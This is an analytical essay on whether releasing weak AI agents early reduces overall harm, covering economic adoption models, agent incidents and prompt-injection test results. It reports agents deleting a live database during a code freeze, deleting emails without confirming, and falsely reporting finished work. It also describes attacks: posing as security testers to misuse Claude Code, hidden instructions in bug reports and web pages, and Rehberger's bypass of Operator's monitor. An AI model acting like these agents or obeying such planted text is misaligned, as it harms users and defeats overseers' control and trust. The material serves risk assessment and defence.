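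In this model, damage grows with an agent's capability, and it keeps growing after an industry is stuck with agents. A weak agent therefore does little damage at first, which seems to support early release. But a firm that can't give up its weak agent will eventually be stuck with a stronger, more damaging one. Low harm at launch doesn't make a release safe unless users can still stop using the agent later.

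Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they consider is to let low-damage industries adopt freely while high-damage industries wait. A similar rule for agents might let them build playlists but not handle payments.

### When learning comes from use

The economist Joshua Gans objected that society doesn't learn about every harm just by waiting. His 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares learning by doing with the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which he calls "lab learning". His own model has two periods, and people can discover harm before the second only if they use AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by then equals the rate of adoption, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance.

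Suppose full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but does damage of 4 if it is harmful. The planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. If the planner has no way to learn more about the system, adopting it makes sense only if the probability that it is harmful is below 25%.

Now suppose that chance is 27%. If use reveals the harm and the planner can reverse adoption, the planner should adopt fully. The expected loss in the first period is 0.08, while the expected gain in the second is 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66, because the planner will continue only if the system proves harmless. If the planner can't reverse adoption, the best first step is about 45% adoption. With a 20% chance of harm, by contrast, the planner would adopt fully if learning were impossible, but should start at about 69% if use brings information and adoption is irreversible. (These figures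 come from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft, because two of its printed solutions contain algebraic slips.)

Gans compares each kind of learning with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| With time or in a laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists see no change |

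An optimist here is someone who would adopt even without learning. Irreversibility weakens the argument for learning by use but doesn't always defeat it, because a pessimist may still find a partial release worth the risk.

Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as medicines, but less well when AI changes how people behave. Generative AI might discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial would miss the later benefit. Agents can misdirect emails, which a short test can catch, but they can also cause a slow loss of skills that it would miss.

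### Why the two models disagree

The models differ mainly in where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it arrives at the same rate however many industries adopt, so early adoption adds risk without teaching anyone anything. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also concede that early adoption might help society learn, or might increase the risks, and they leave experiments in a few industries for future work. Gans assumes that information comes only from use, which gives society a reason to adopt before it is confident. The harm from a mistaken decision then depends on how reversible adoption is.

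Gans also assumes that the damage in his model's second period is the same kind and size as in the first, so what people learn from early use remains valid. This assumption matters more for agents than for most products, and it may not hold for them, because the second period brings a much stronger agent, which may fail in new ways.

Gans's model assumes that learning is proportional to the scale of release, which favors wide release. If a trial with 1% of users would reveal most of the harms, there would be little reason to involve the other 99%. His practical advice is more cautious than the model might suggest. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

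### Mandatory trials

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an AI system to everyone or beta test it on a limited group, whose size can vary. A larger group makes a useful result more likely, but each additional user raises the chance by less. Suppose the chance rises with the square root of the number of users, and a test on 10,000 people is certain to produce useful information. A test on 2,500 people then has a 50% chance, and a test on 100 people has a 10% chance.

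Without regulation, the developer tests on too many people or skips the test, because it ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic than the public. Under the square-root rule, a developer that sees twice as much benefit per unit of cost as society does will choose a trial four times as large, unless it reaches the point where more users add no information. Taxes on expected harm don't reliably fix this, because the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. In the model, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the size of the test, then use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), combined mandatory testing with liability for harm instead.

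Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Their model supports learning from real users, but not letting the company decide how many users get access. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer limiting access in order to learn about risks.

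Their result requires that the regulator can reverse the release. If it can't, there is no testing stage, and the regulator should either approve the system at the outset or forbid it. This is partly because they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so information can't improve any later decision. In Gans's model the second period still counts, and a partial irreversible release can be worthwhile because it informs the decision whether to release the system to everyone else.

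### Speed limits and the cost of waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The firm chooses how far to scale up, and it can't scale back down. It is more willing to take risks than society is, and may know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

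That policy is a cap on how quickly the firm can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose for itself, but the firm may go more slowly. Going more slowly would also be good for society, since everyone else should want to avoid a risk that deters a risk-loving firm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, had recommended a fixed tax and a hard limit on experimentation.

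An adjustable cap resembles a staged release. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under their assumptions, it is the only one of the policies with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This is attractive, given how often Anthropic has rewritten its own thresholds. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the cap should be, and in their model nobody can withdraw a technology once it is in use.

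Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models safety knowledge in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) as coming from the computing power a company spends on safety research. Neither waiting nor serving customers is enough to produce it. The same computing power could serve customers or develop stronger models, so running a popular agent can slow down the research meant to make it safe.

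Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period after AI automates software engineering. Keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe below his ceiling would require safety research to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57. This would take about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and a rival's progress limits the whole period to 30 months. The plan therefore fails if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Advocates of waiting and of early release both need evidence for the benefits they expect, whether from work done during the delay or from experience with released agents.

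### A worked example

None of these models fits weak agents exactly, since the early-release argument needs lessons that transfer to a stronger system and critics fear that early use will increase exposure to that system. A simpler calculation includes both effects. It is only an illustration, and it leaves aside the ordinary benefits of using agents. It uses four quantities:

- *L* is the expected later loss from strong agents if nobody releases weak ones early.
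- *h* is the harm that the early release does.
- *s* is the share of the later loss that its lessons prevent.
- *k* is the proportional rise in later exposure caused by entrenchment, meaning the habits, dependence and products that build up around early agents.

Without early release, the total loss is *L*. With it, entrenchment raises the later loss to *L*(1 + *k*), the lessons reduce that to *L*(1 + *k*)(1 − *s*), and society also suffers *h*. Early release lowers total harm only if

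*h* + *L*(1 + *k*)(1 − *s*) < *L*,

which rearranges to

*L*[(1 + *k*)*s* − *k*] > *h*.

Suppose the lessons prevent 30% of the later loss and entrenchment raises exposure by 20%. The bracket is then 1.2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.16, so early release reduces total loss if its own harm is less than 16% of *L*. If the lessons prevent only 10%, the bracket is −0.08, and early release increases total loss even if the weak agents do no harm.

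The break-even point, where the bracket is zero, is

*s* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

If early release increases later exposure by 20% (*k* = 0.2), its lessons have to prevent more than about 17% of the later loss before they can justify any early harm. That threshold rises to a third if exposure increases by 50% (*k* = 0.5), and to half if exposure doubles.

When *L* is very large, *h* hardly matters. Someone who fears a catastrophe from strong agents should therefore care more about whether *s* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*) than about the harm weak agents did, such as misdirecting emails. Evidence that early agents did little damage can't settle the dispute by itself.

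A limited release changes all three of the other quantities. It lowers *h* because the agent performs fewer tasks, and it lowers *k* because fewer people and businesses come to depend on the agent. It probably lowers *s* too, but by less if the first users find most of the faults. With *L* set at 100, some invented numbers show how the balance can shift:

| Type of release | *s* | *k* | *h* | Reduction in total harm |
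|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad public release | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Limited public preview | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1 | 17.4 |
| Small closed trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

The limited preview does best here even though it teaches less than the broad release. But if it taught no more than the closed trial, with *s* at 0.05, it would reduce harm by only 2.1 and the broad release would come out ahead. A preview could teach this little about attacks if criminals ignore an agent until it has many users. A broad release also has to be better than the alternatives, not just doing nothing. If a preview would have prevented 20 points of the later loss anyway, those points don't count in favour of a broad release.

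Nobody has measured any of these quantities directly, but the evidence below bears on three of them. Records of accidents and attacks help to estimate *h*, how well old fixes work on newer models helps to estimate *s*, and the loosening of restrictions after launch gives some indication of *k*.

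## Whether weak agents did little harm at scale

Early release is low-risk only if weak agents do little harm. The total harm depends on how many people use an agent and what they let it access, as well as on how capable it is. A weak agent with millions of users can do more damage in total than a more capable one with a thousand.

### From one agent's errors to total harm

The expected harm from an agent over a month is roughly

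*N* × *p* × *d* + *N* × *q* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share that go wrong in ordinary ways, and *d* is the average damage when they do. The second term covers disasters: *q* is the tiny share of tasks that end in a very large loss, and *D* is the size of that loss. A better model mainly lowers *p*. The number of tasks depends on how popular the agent is, and the damage depends largely on which accounts and files people connect it to.

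The figures in this table are invented, but the preview's error rate is close to the rate OpenAI's tests implied for Operator with confirmation requests. In every column, one task in 100 million ends in a loss of $5 million.

| Per month | Preview | Mass-market product | Same product with access to payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Ordinary error rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
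| Ordinary errors | 500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Average damage per error | $20 | $20 | $100 |
| Ordinary losses | $10,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss from disasters | $5,000 | $5 million | $5 million |

The mass-market product is ten times as reliable as the preview, but people give it a thousand times as many tasks, so its ordinary errors do a hundred times as much harm in total. In *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, Montti (2026) reports that a senior scientist at the company said any system at scale will naturally fail.

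The preview has about a 1% chance of producing a disaster over a full year, while the mass-market product produces about one a month. If little goes wrong in the preview, that is decent evidence about ordinary errors but almost no evidence about disasters, which cause most of the mass-market product's harm.

Criminal use is different because the harm comes when the agent succeeds. A weak model should make criminals' attacks less damaging, but how much less depends on how easily they can try again. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any given organisation, an attacker who uses it against 30 has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

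### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose platform hosted both the app and its database. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

The agent then deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the rollback function and it worked.

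The product's design was at fault as well as the model, because the explicit instruction that the model ignored was the only protection for the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Over the weekend, the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin could also have known that the agent was wrong about the rollback, since The Stack quoted documentation stating that rollbacks include database changes.

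In this case, the agent's weakness caused the deletion and did nothing to limit the harm. The agent's false report could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it, but he recovered the data with the rollback function. He told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such claims, and described the experience as "good, important steps on a journey".

This is close to what defenders of early release hope for, where a mistake does little harm, is quickly repaired and leaves the user wiser. But it did little harm because a working copy of the data existed. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted a production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026).

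### Criminals and spies using Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands directly on a computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how one criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless victims paid, with demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Seventeen demands in that range would total between $1.3 million and $8.5 million or more, not counting the harm to people whose medical records were stolen. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Anthropic called the case unprecedented.

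An attacker caused this harm by giving the model a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity, but closing accounts doesn't recover stolen records. The model's weakness doesn't seem to have protected the victims much. Anthropic concluded that one person with an AI agent could now do as much damage as a criminal team.

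Anthropic detected a second campaign in mid-September. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators again posed as legitimate security testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts doubted that figure.

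The model's weakness did limit the harm in this case. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company took ten days to map the operation, ban the accounts and notify the organisations affected. People had closely directed the earlier extortion campaign, and Anthropic was struck by how quickly attackers had come to rely on less human direction.

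Krebs on Security (2026) describes a third campaign, in which a Russian-speaking attacker with little technical skill used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. Amazon, which investigated, found that the attacker gave up on well-defended systems and moved on to easier ones. The attacker's limits therefore protected organisations with good security but not those with weak passwords.

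The two hacking campaigns that used Claude Code took place while computer-use agents still scored below the students on OSWorld. An agent that types commands doesn't have to aim a cursor, so a model can already be useful to a hacker even if it is poor at using a desktop. In the early-release argument, "weak" has to mean weak at tasks that cause harm, which OSWorld doesn't measure.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025. People run it on their own computers, where it can act without waiting for a prompt. Krebs on Security points out that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including email, files and chat. No company hosts it, so none can switch it off for everyone, as OpenAI could with Operator.

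Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her copy of the agent to confirm before acting. In February 2026 it began deleting her emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Like Replit's model, it failed to follow an instruction, but this time the user had given it the access herself.

Other OpenClaw problems came from how users set up the software, so a smarter model would not have prevented them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of installations that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Anyone who found one could read the passwords and months of private messages stored there.

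An attacker also used an AI agent to spread OpenClaw to people who hadn't asked for it. The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, used a Claude-based agent to read incoming bug reports, and the attacker hid an instruction in one. After exploiting several further flaws, the attacker got OpenClaw into an official Cline update, which installed it on thousands of machines with full system access. The attacker was responsible, but the attack began with an agent that was allowed to act on text from strangers.

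In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied such failures more systematically. They gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and control of isolated machines, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break the agents. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent disabled its owner's email client to protect a secret that somebody else had asked it to keep. In several cases, agents reported finishing work they hadn't done.

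These agents were also less independent than their software allowed. They could schedule their own work, but they rarely did and kept asking people for instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Here, weakness clearly limited what could go wrong. The study can't show how often ordinary users would meet the failures it describes, because Shapira and colleagues looked for examples and didn't estimate a rate. They also gave the agents more access than OpenClaw's default settings do, and let untrusted people talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice.

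### The share of actions that are risky

These are bad cases that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence of what most agents usually do. The best evidence of that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

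Anthropic also had Claude score the actions for risk from 1 to 10 and grouped similar ones. Most actions scored at the low end. The highest average score among the riskiest groups it listed was 6.0, and Anthropic suspected that many of the worst-looking actions were security tests. Nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the result and undo it.

This supports the claim that ordinary agent use was low-risk, but the scale calculation applies here too. In a sample of about a million actions, 0.8% is roughly 8,000 irreversible ones. Most were presumably intended, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. If one in a hundred was a mistake, that would be 80 irreversible mistakes per million actions. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a job with 50 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least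 one, though they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

Reversible actions aren't necessarily safe, either. The Replit deletion was reversible, but it alarmed many people. The spies in the September campaign split their attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic's study judged tool calls one at a time, a method that could rate much of an espionage operation as routine work.

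Anthropic acknowledged this limit and several others. It could see only its own customers' activity, and it relied on Claude to label the actions. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled actions as having involvement when they had none. The true share with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%, which leaves more than a quarter with no human involvement. People were also involved in fewer of the actions in highly complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are harder to spot, than in the simplest tasks (87%).

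Defenders can add that no known catastrophe came from the first releases of computer use or Operator. The agents that broke into outside companies' systems from mid-2026 were much stronger. The lack of catastrophes from the early releases is evidence for premise 2 and against the view of critics who predicted early disaster, but it supports only a modest conclusion about rare events. If the early previews had handled ten million tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in ten million. At that rate, 100 million tasks would produce about 30 catastrophes.

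### Why the incident figures disagree

Nobody has a reliable count of the harm agents have done. Public databases depend heavily on what victims disclose and what journalists find interesting, and they can be wrong even about well-publicized cases. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated text, refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin's own posts, which LatestLY reproduced, report that the rollback worked.

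Many other cases are never recorded in a database. A company that loses a day's work to an agent has little reason to announce it. The public knows about the two Claude Code campaigns because Anthropic looked for misuse and chose to publish what it found. Nobody can do the same when criminals download a model and run it themselves.

Surveying companies directly avoids this problem, but the results differ widely. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) covers a poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries for the software company Dataiku. In the poll, 31% said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In Britain the figure was 53%. Less than a month later, Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year* (2026) reported a much higher British figure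 from another software company, ServiceNow.

Other surveys that autumn gave results in between. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Gravitee, and Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers one by the research firm EMA. Mills reports that three in four businesses told BSI Group, a standards body, that they had experienced an AI failure, though these failures did not necessarily involve agents.

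Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. An agent that opens the wrong folder has acted out of scope, but it may not have broken a policy or affected a customer. Dataiku, Gravitee and ServiceNow also sell products for managing AI systems, so they benefit when companies worry about agents.

Even if every company answered honestly, a survey of this kind would be hard to use, because it counts companies that have had at least one incident. Suppose one task in 10,000 causes an incident. A company that gives agents 1,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of having at least one incident, and a company that gives them 20,000 has about an 86% chance. The survey figure could therefore rise from about 10% to 86% just because companies used agents more. The survey also counts a misfiled document and a stolen customer database as one incident each. Assessing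 premise 2 requires knowing the losses per task, so companies would have to report both the size of their losses and how many tasks their agents had performed.

### How long agents stayed weak

On OSWorld, agents went from failing most tasks to outscoring the students in 17 months:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | The model behind Operator | 38.1% |
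| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 47.3% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The students scored about 72.4%. The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, because XLANG, the group that maintains the test, fixed more than 300 problems with it in July 2025. OpenAI reported the later GPT scores side by side, and both are from the repaired version. Its models gained almost 28 points in about three months, so anyone using OpenAI's scores to judge how long agents would stay weak had very little warning. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results, which by August also included another company's agent system at 90.2%.

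These scores miss some of the agents' mistakes because OSWorld checks only the end result. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, broke over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 steps and checked those as well. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the ordinary test. Agents still clicked on the wrong things and took actions unrelated to the task. Such errors matter because an agent can do something harmful on the way to producing the right spreadsheet.

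METR measures a different kind of strength, which it calls a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

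The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere between roughly 2 and 12 hours.

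Whether 17 months was long enough depends on who had to learn. It was ample for a company with a simple design fault: Replit began its repairs within days. But much of the period passed before there was any serious harm to learn from. The Replit deletion came nine months after Anthropic launched computer use, and Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign a month after the deletion. GPT-5.4 outscored the students only eight months after the deletion.

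Slower institutions had much less chance. An insurer that collects claims for a year before setting a price will base that price on the previous year's agents. A legislature that started drafting rules the day Anthropic launched computer use and took two years would have passed them in October 2026, seven months after GPT-5.4 beat the students.

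## What early release taught about prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions written by a stranger, is the best-measured test of whether developers learn from releasing agents early. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned about it when they launched their agents, and both have since published attack success rates, which have fallen substantially on most of their tests. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement required releasing the agents to the public.

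### Why agents obey strangers

Ordinary software usually keeps a program's instructions separate from the data it processes. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and the text of every page or email it opens in the same input. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that early chatbots dealt with a single user, whereas a conversation may now include content from many sources. If a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, one of them may contain a request for the user's bank statements. The model has to work out that this request came from someone with no authority to make it.

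The agent can't ignore every instruction in outside content, because users often want it to follow some of them, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting. OpenAI trains its models to give some sources more authority than others, but a model applies that ranking by judgement and sometimes gets it wrong. Companies therefore also use classifiers to scan what the agent reads and add checks on what it does.

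### Operator and Rehberger's attack

Before launching Operator, OpenAI tested it on 31 scenarios in which earlier versions of the model had obeyed hostile text. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards, 47% with only warnings added to its prompt, and 23% in its final form. Reviewers who read the remaining failures found only one truly concerning.

Before the launch, OpenAI also built and refined a monitor that watched the screen and paused the agent if it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts collected from testing sessions. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

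Johann Rehberger got past the monitor within weeks of the launch. His *ChatGPT Operator*, published on Embrace The Red in February 2025, describes how text on a web page could send Operator to a site where the user was logged in. Operator then copied private details, such as a home address and phone number, and passed them to a page he controlled. Operator usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but he found a way to leak the data without submitting one.

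Rehberger told OpenAI about the attack about three weeks before he published. It kept working for roughly two of those weeks and then stopped, and OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed. He thought other bypasses very likely existed.

This is the clearest case of a public preview improving an agent's defences, since Rehberger needed only a $200 subscription. But the fix probably came from his report rather than from OpenAI watching how people used the product. Some of his early attempts had set off the monitor, yet it still didn't stop him when he tried again a few days later.

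In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model. Susceptibility on the same test fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI had trained the new model against these risks with the same data and techniques as the old one, and kept the same monitor. Four months of public use had therefore made little measurable difference, although a test built from old attacks could not have measured the fix for Rehberger's attack.

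### Claude's Chrome extension

Anthropic began piloting a browser extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* argued that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. The company had tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude acting without asking for the user's approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one early attack, an email about "mailbox hygiene" got Claude to delete the user's messages.

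Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", but it was lower than the rate for Anthropic's original computer use feature, which had been in public beta for ten months.

By November Anthropic was using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With the pilot's original safeguards, 10.7% of the attacks that Claude Sonnet 4 encountered succeeded, compared with 2.0% with improved safeguards. For the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 7.6% and 1.4%, so the improved safeguards reduced successful attacks more than the newer model did. Anthropic then opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan.

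The company released the extension to all paying customers in summer 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the pilot-era test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Among attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. With all the new safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5.

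The new test also makes the November result look less impressive. Anthropic's best safeguards at that time had cut Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4% on the old test, which used techniques Anthropic already knew, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% on the new one, which used stronger techniques.

### OpenAI's results in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) scores models on resisting known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to a user's other apps. The score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder set of attacks, which arrived through search results and other tools, it rose from 0.423 to 0.910.

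OpenAI added results from an automated attacker in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user types a message that tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the hostile text is in an email, web page or file. An agent that reads text written by strangers is mainly exposed to indirect attacks, which succeeded about 75 times as often.

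The indirect rate on OpenAI's own test fell 18-fold, to 0.21%, with the next major model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also had Astra tested on 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In that test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

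### Why the rates don't form one curve

Operator's 23% and Astra's 0.21% come from different tests, so they don't show that agents became a hundred times safer in twenty months. The choice of test can change the result by at least that much. Opus 4.5, which several groups tested, is a good example.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder reported much higher rates for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

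| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | All attempts, by contestants of varying skill | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's 2025 browser test | Attacks the model encountered, with new safeguards | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's 2026 browser test | Attacks that reached the model, with the 2025 safeguards | 16.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success on a single attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
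| Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63.0% |

If each attempt on the benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is much weaker against others, a difference that can't be seen in an average rate.

How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on the agent's task. According to Anthropic figures quoted by SuperAlign, a security vendor, an attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, but succeeded 78.6% of the time when it operated a desktop, and 57.1% of the time when it did so with extra safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% in a test of 129 browser environments without safeguards. Anthropic reports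 a rate below 0.08% for the same model on a different internal test with its current safeguards.

Companies also choose which tests to keep. Operator's test consisted of attacks that had beaten older models, so it made those models look especially weak. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped tests in 2026 once their models scored nearly perfectly, which is sensible but means later models can't be compared with earlier ones on those tests. VentureBeat found that Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

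Comparisons between models or safeguards are sound only when they use the same test. Nearly all of those comparisons show improvement, so the progress is real, though no single number can measure it.

### Why neither company expects a complete fix

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. If 100,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works 0.2% of the time, it will hijack about 200 of them.

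### Where the improvements came from

Research, rather than early release, revealed the problem of indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2022 and 2023, and by 2024 academics had built AgentDojo to test agents against it. Developers still had to learn which attacks worked on real products and how to stop them.

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that several researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent. But when OpenAI announced a security update that December, it attributed the update to attacks found by an automated attacker inside the company, a language model it had trained to break the agent. In one attack, an email caused an agent that was supposed to write an out-of-office reply to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.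 The automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's tests with human attackers.

Unlike members of the public, an internal attacker can rehearse an attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning to see why the attack failed. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later version that OpenAI tried on a copy of Gray Swan's contest. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI had used earlier versions to train every production model since GPT-5.3. One of those earlier versions discovered a kind of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

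All of this could be done without customers, though it needed strong models, because the attacker improves with the model behind it. A company that had kept its agents private until 2026 could still have built such an attacker and used it before launch, which weakens the case for releasing early.

Contests can supply much of what uninvited researchers offer. Gray Swan gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. The contestants' success rate was about the same at the end as at the beginning, so they had not run out of ideas. But they attacked models in prepared scenarios and could see the conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker usually can't. Rehberger attacked a finished product and exploited a gap between its safeguards, which a contest that tests only the model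 could easily miss.

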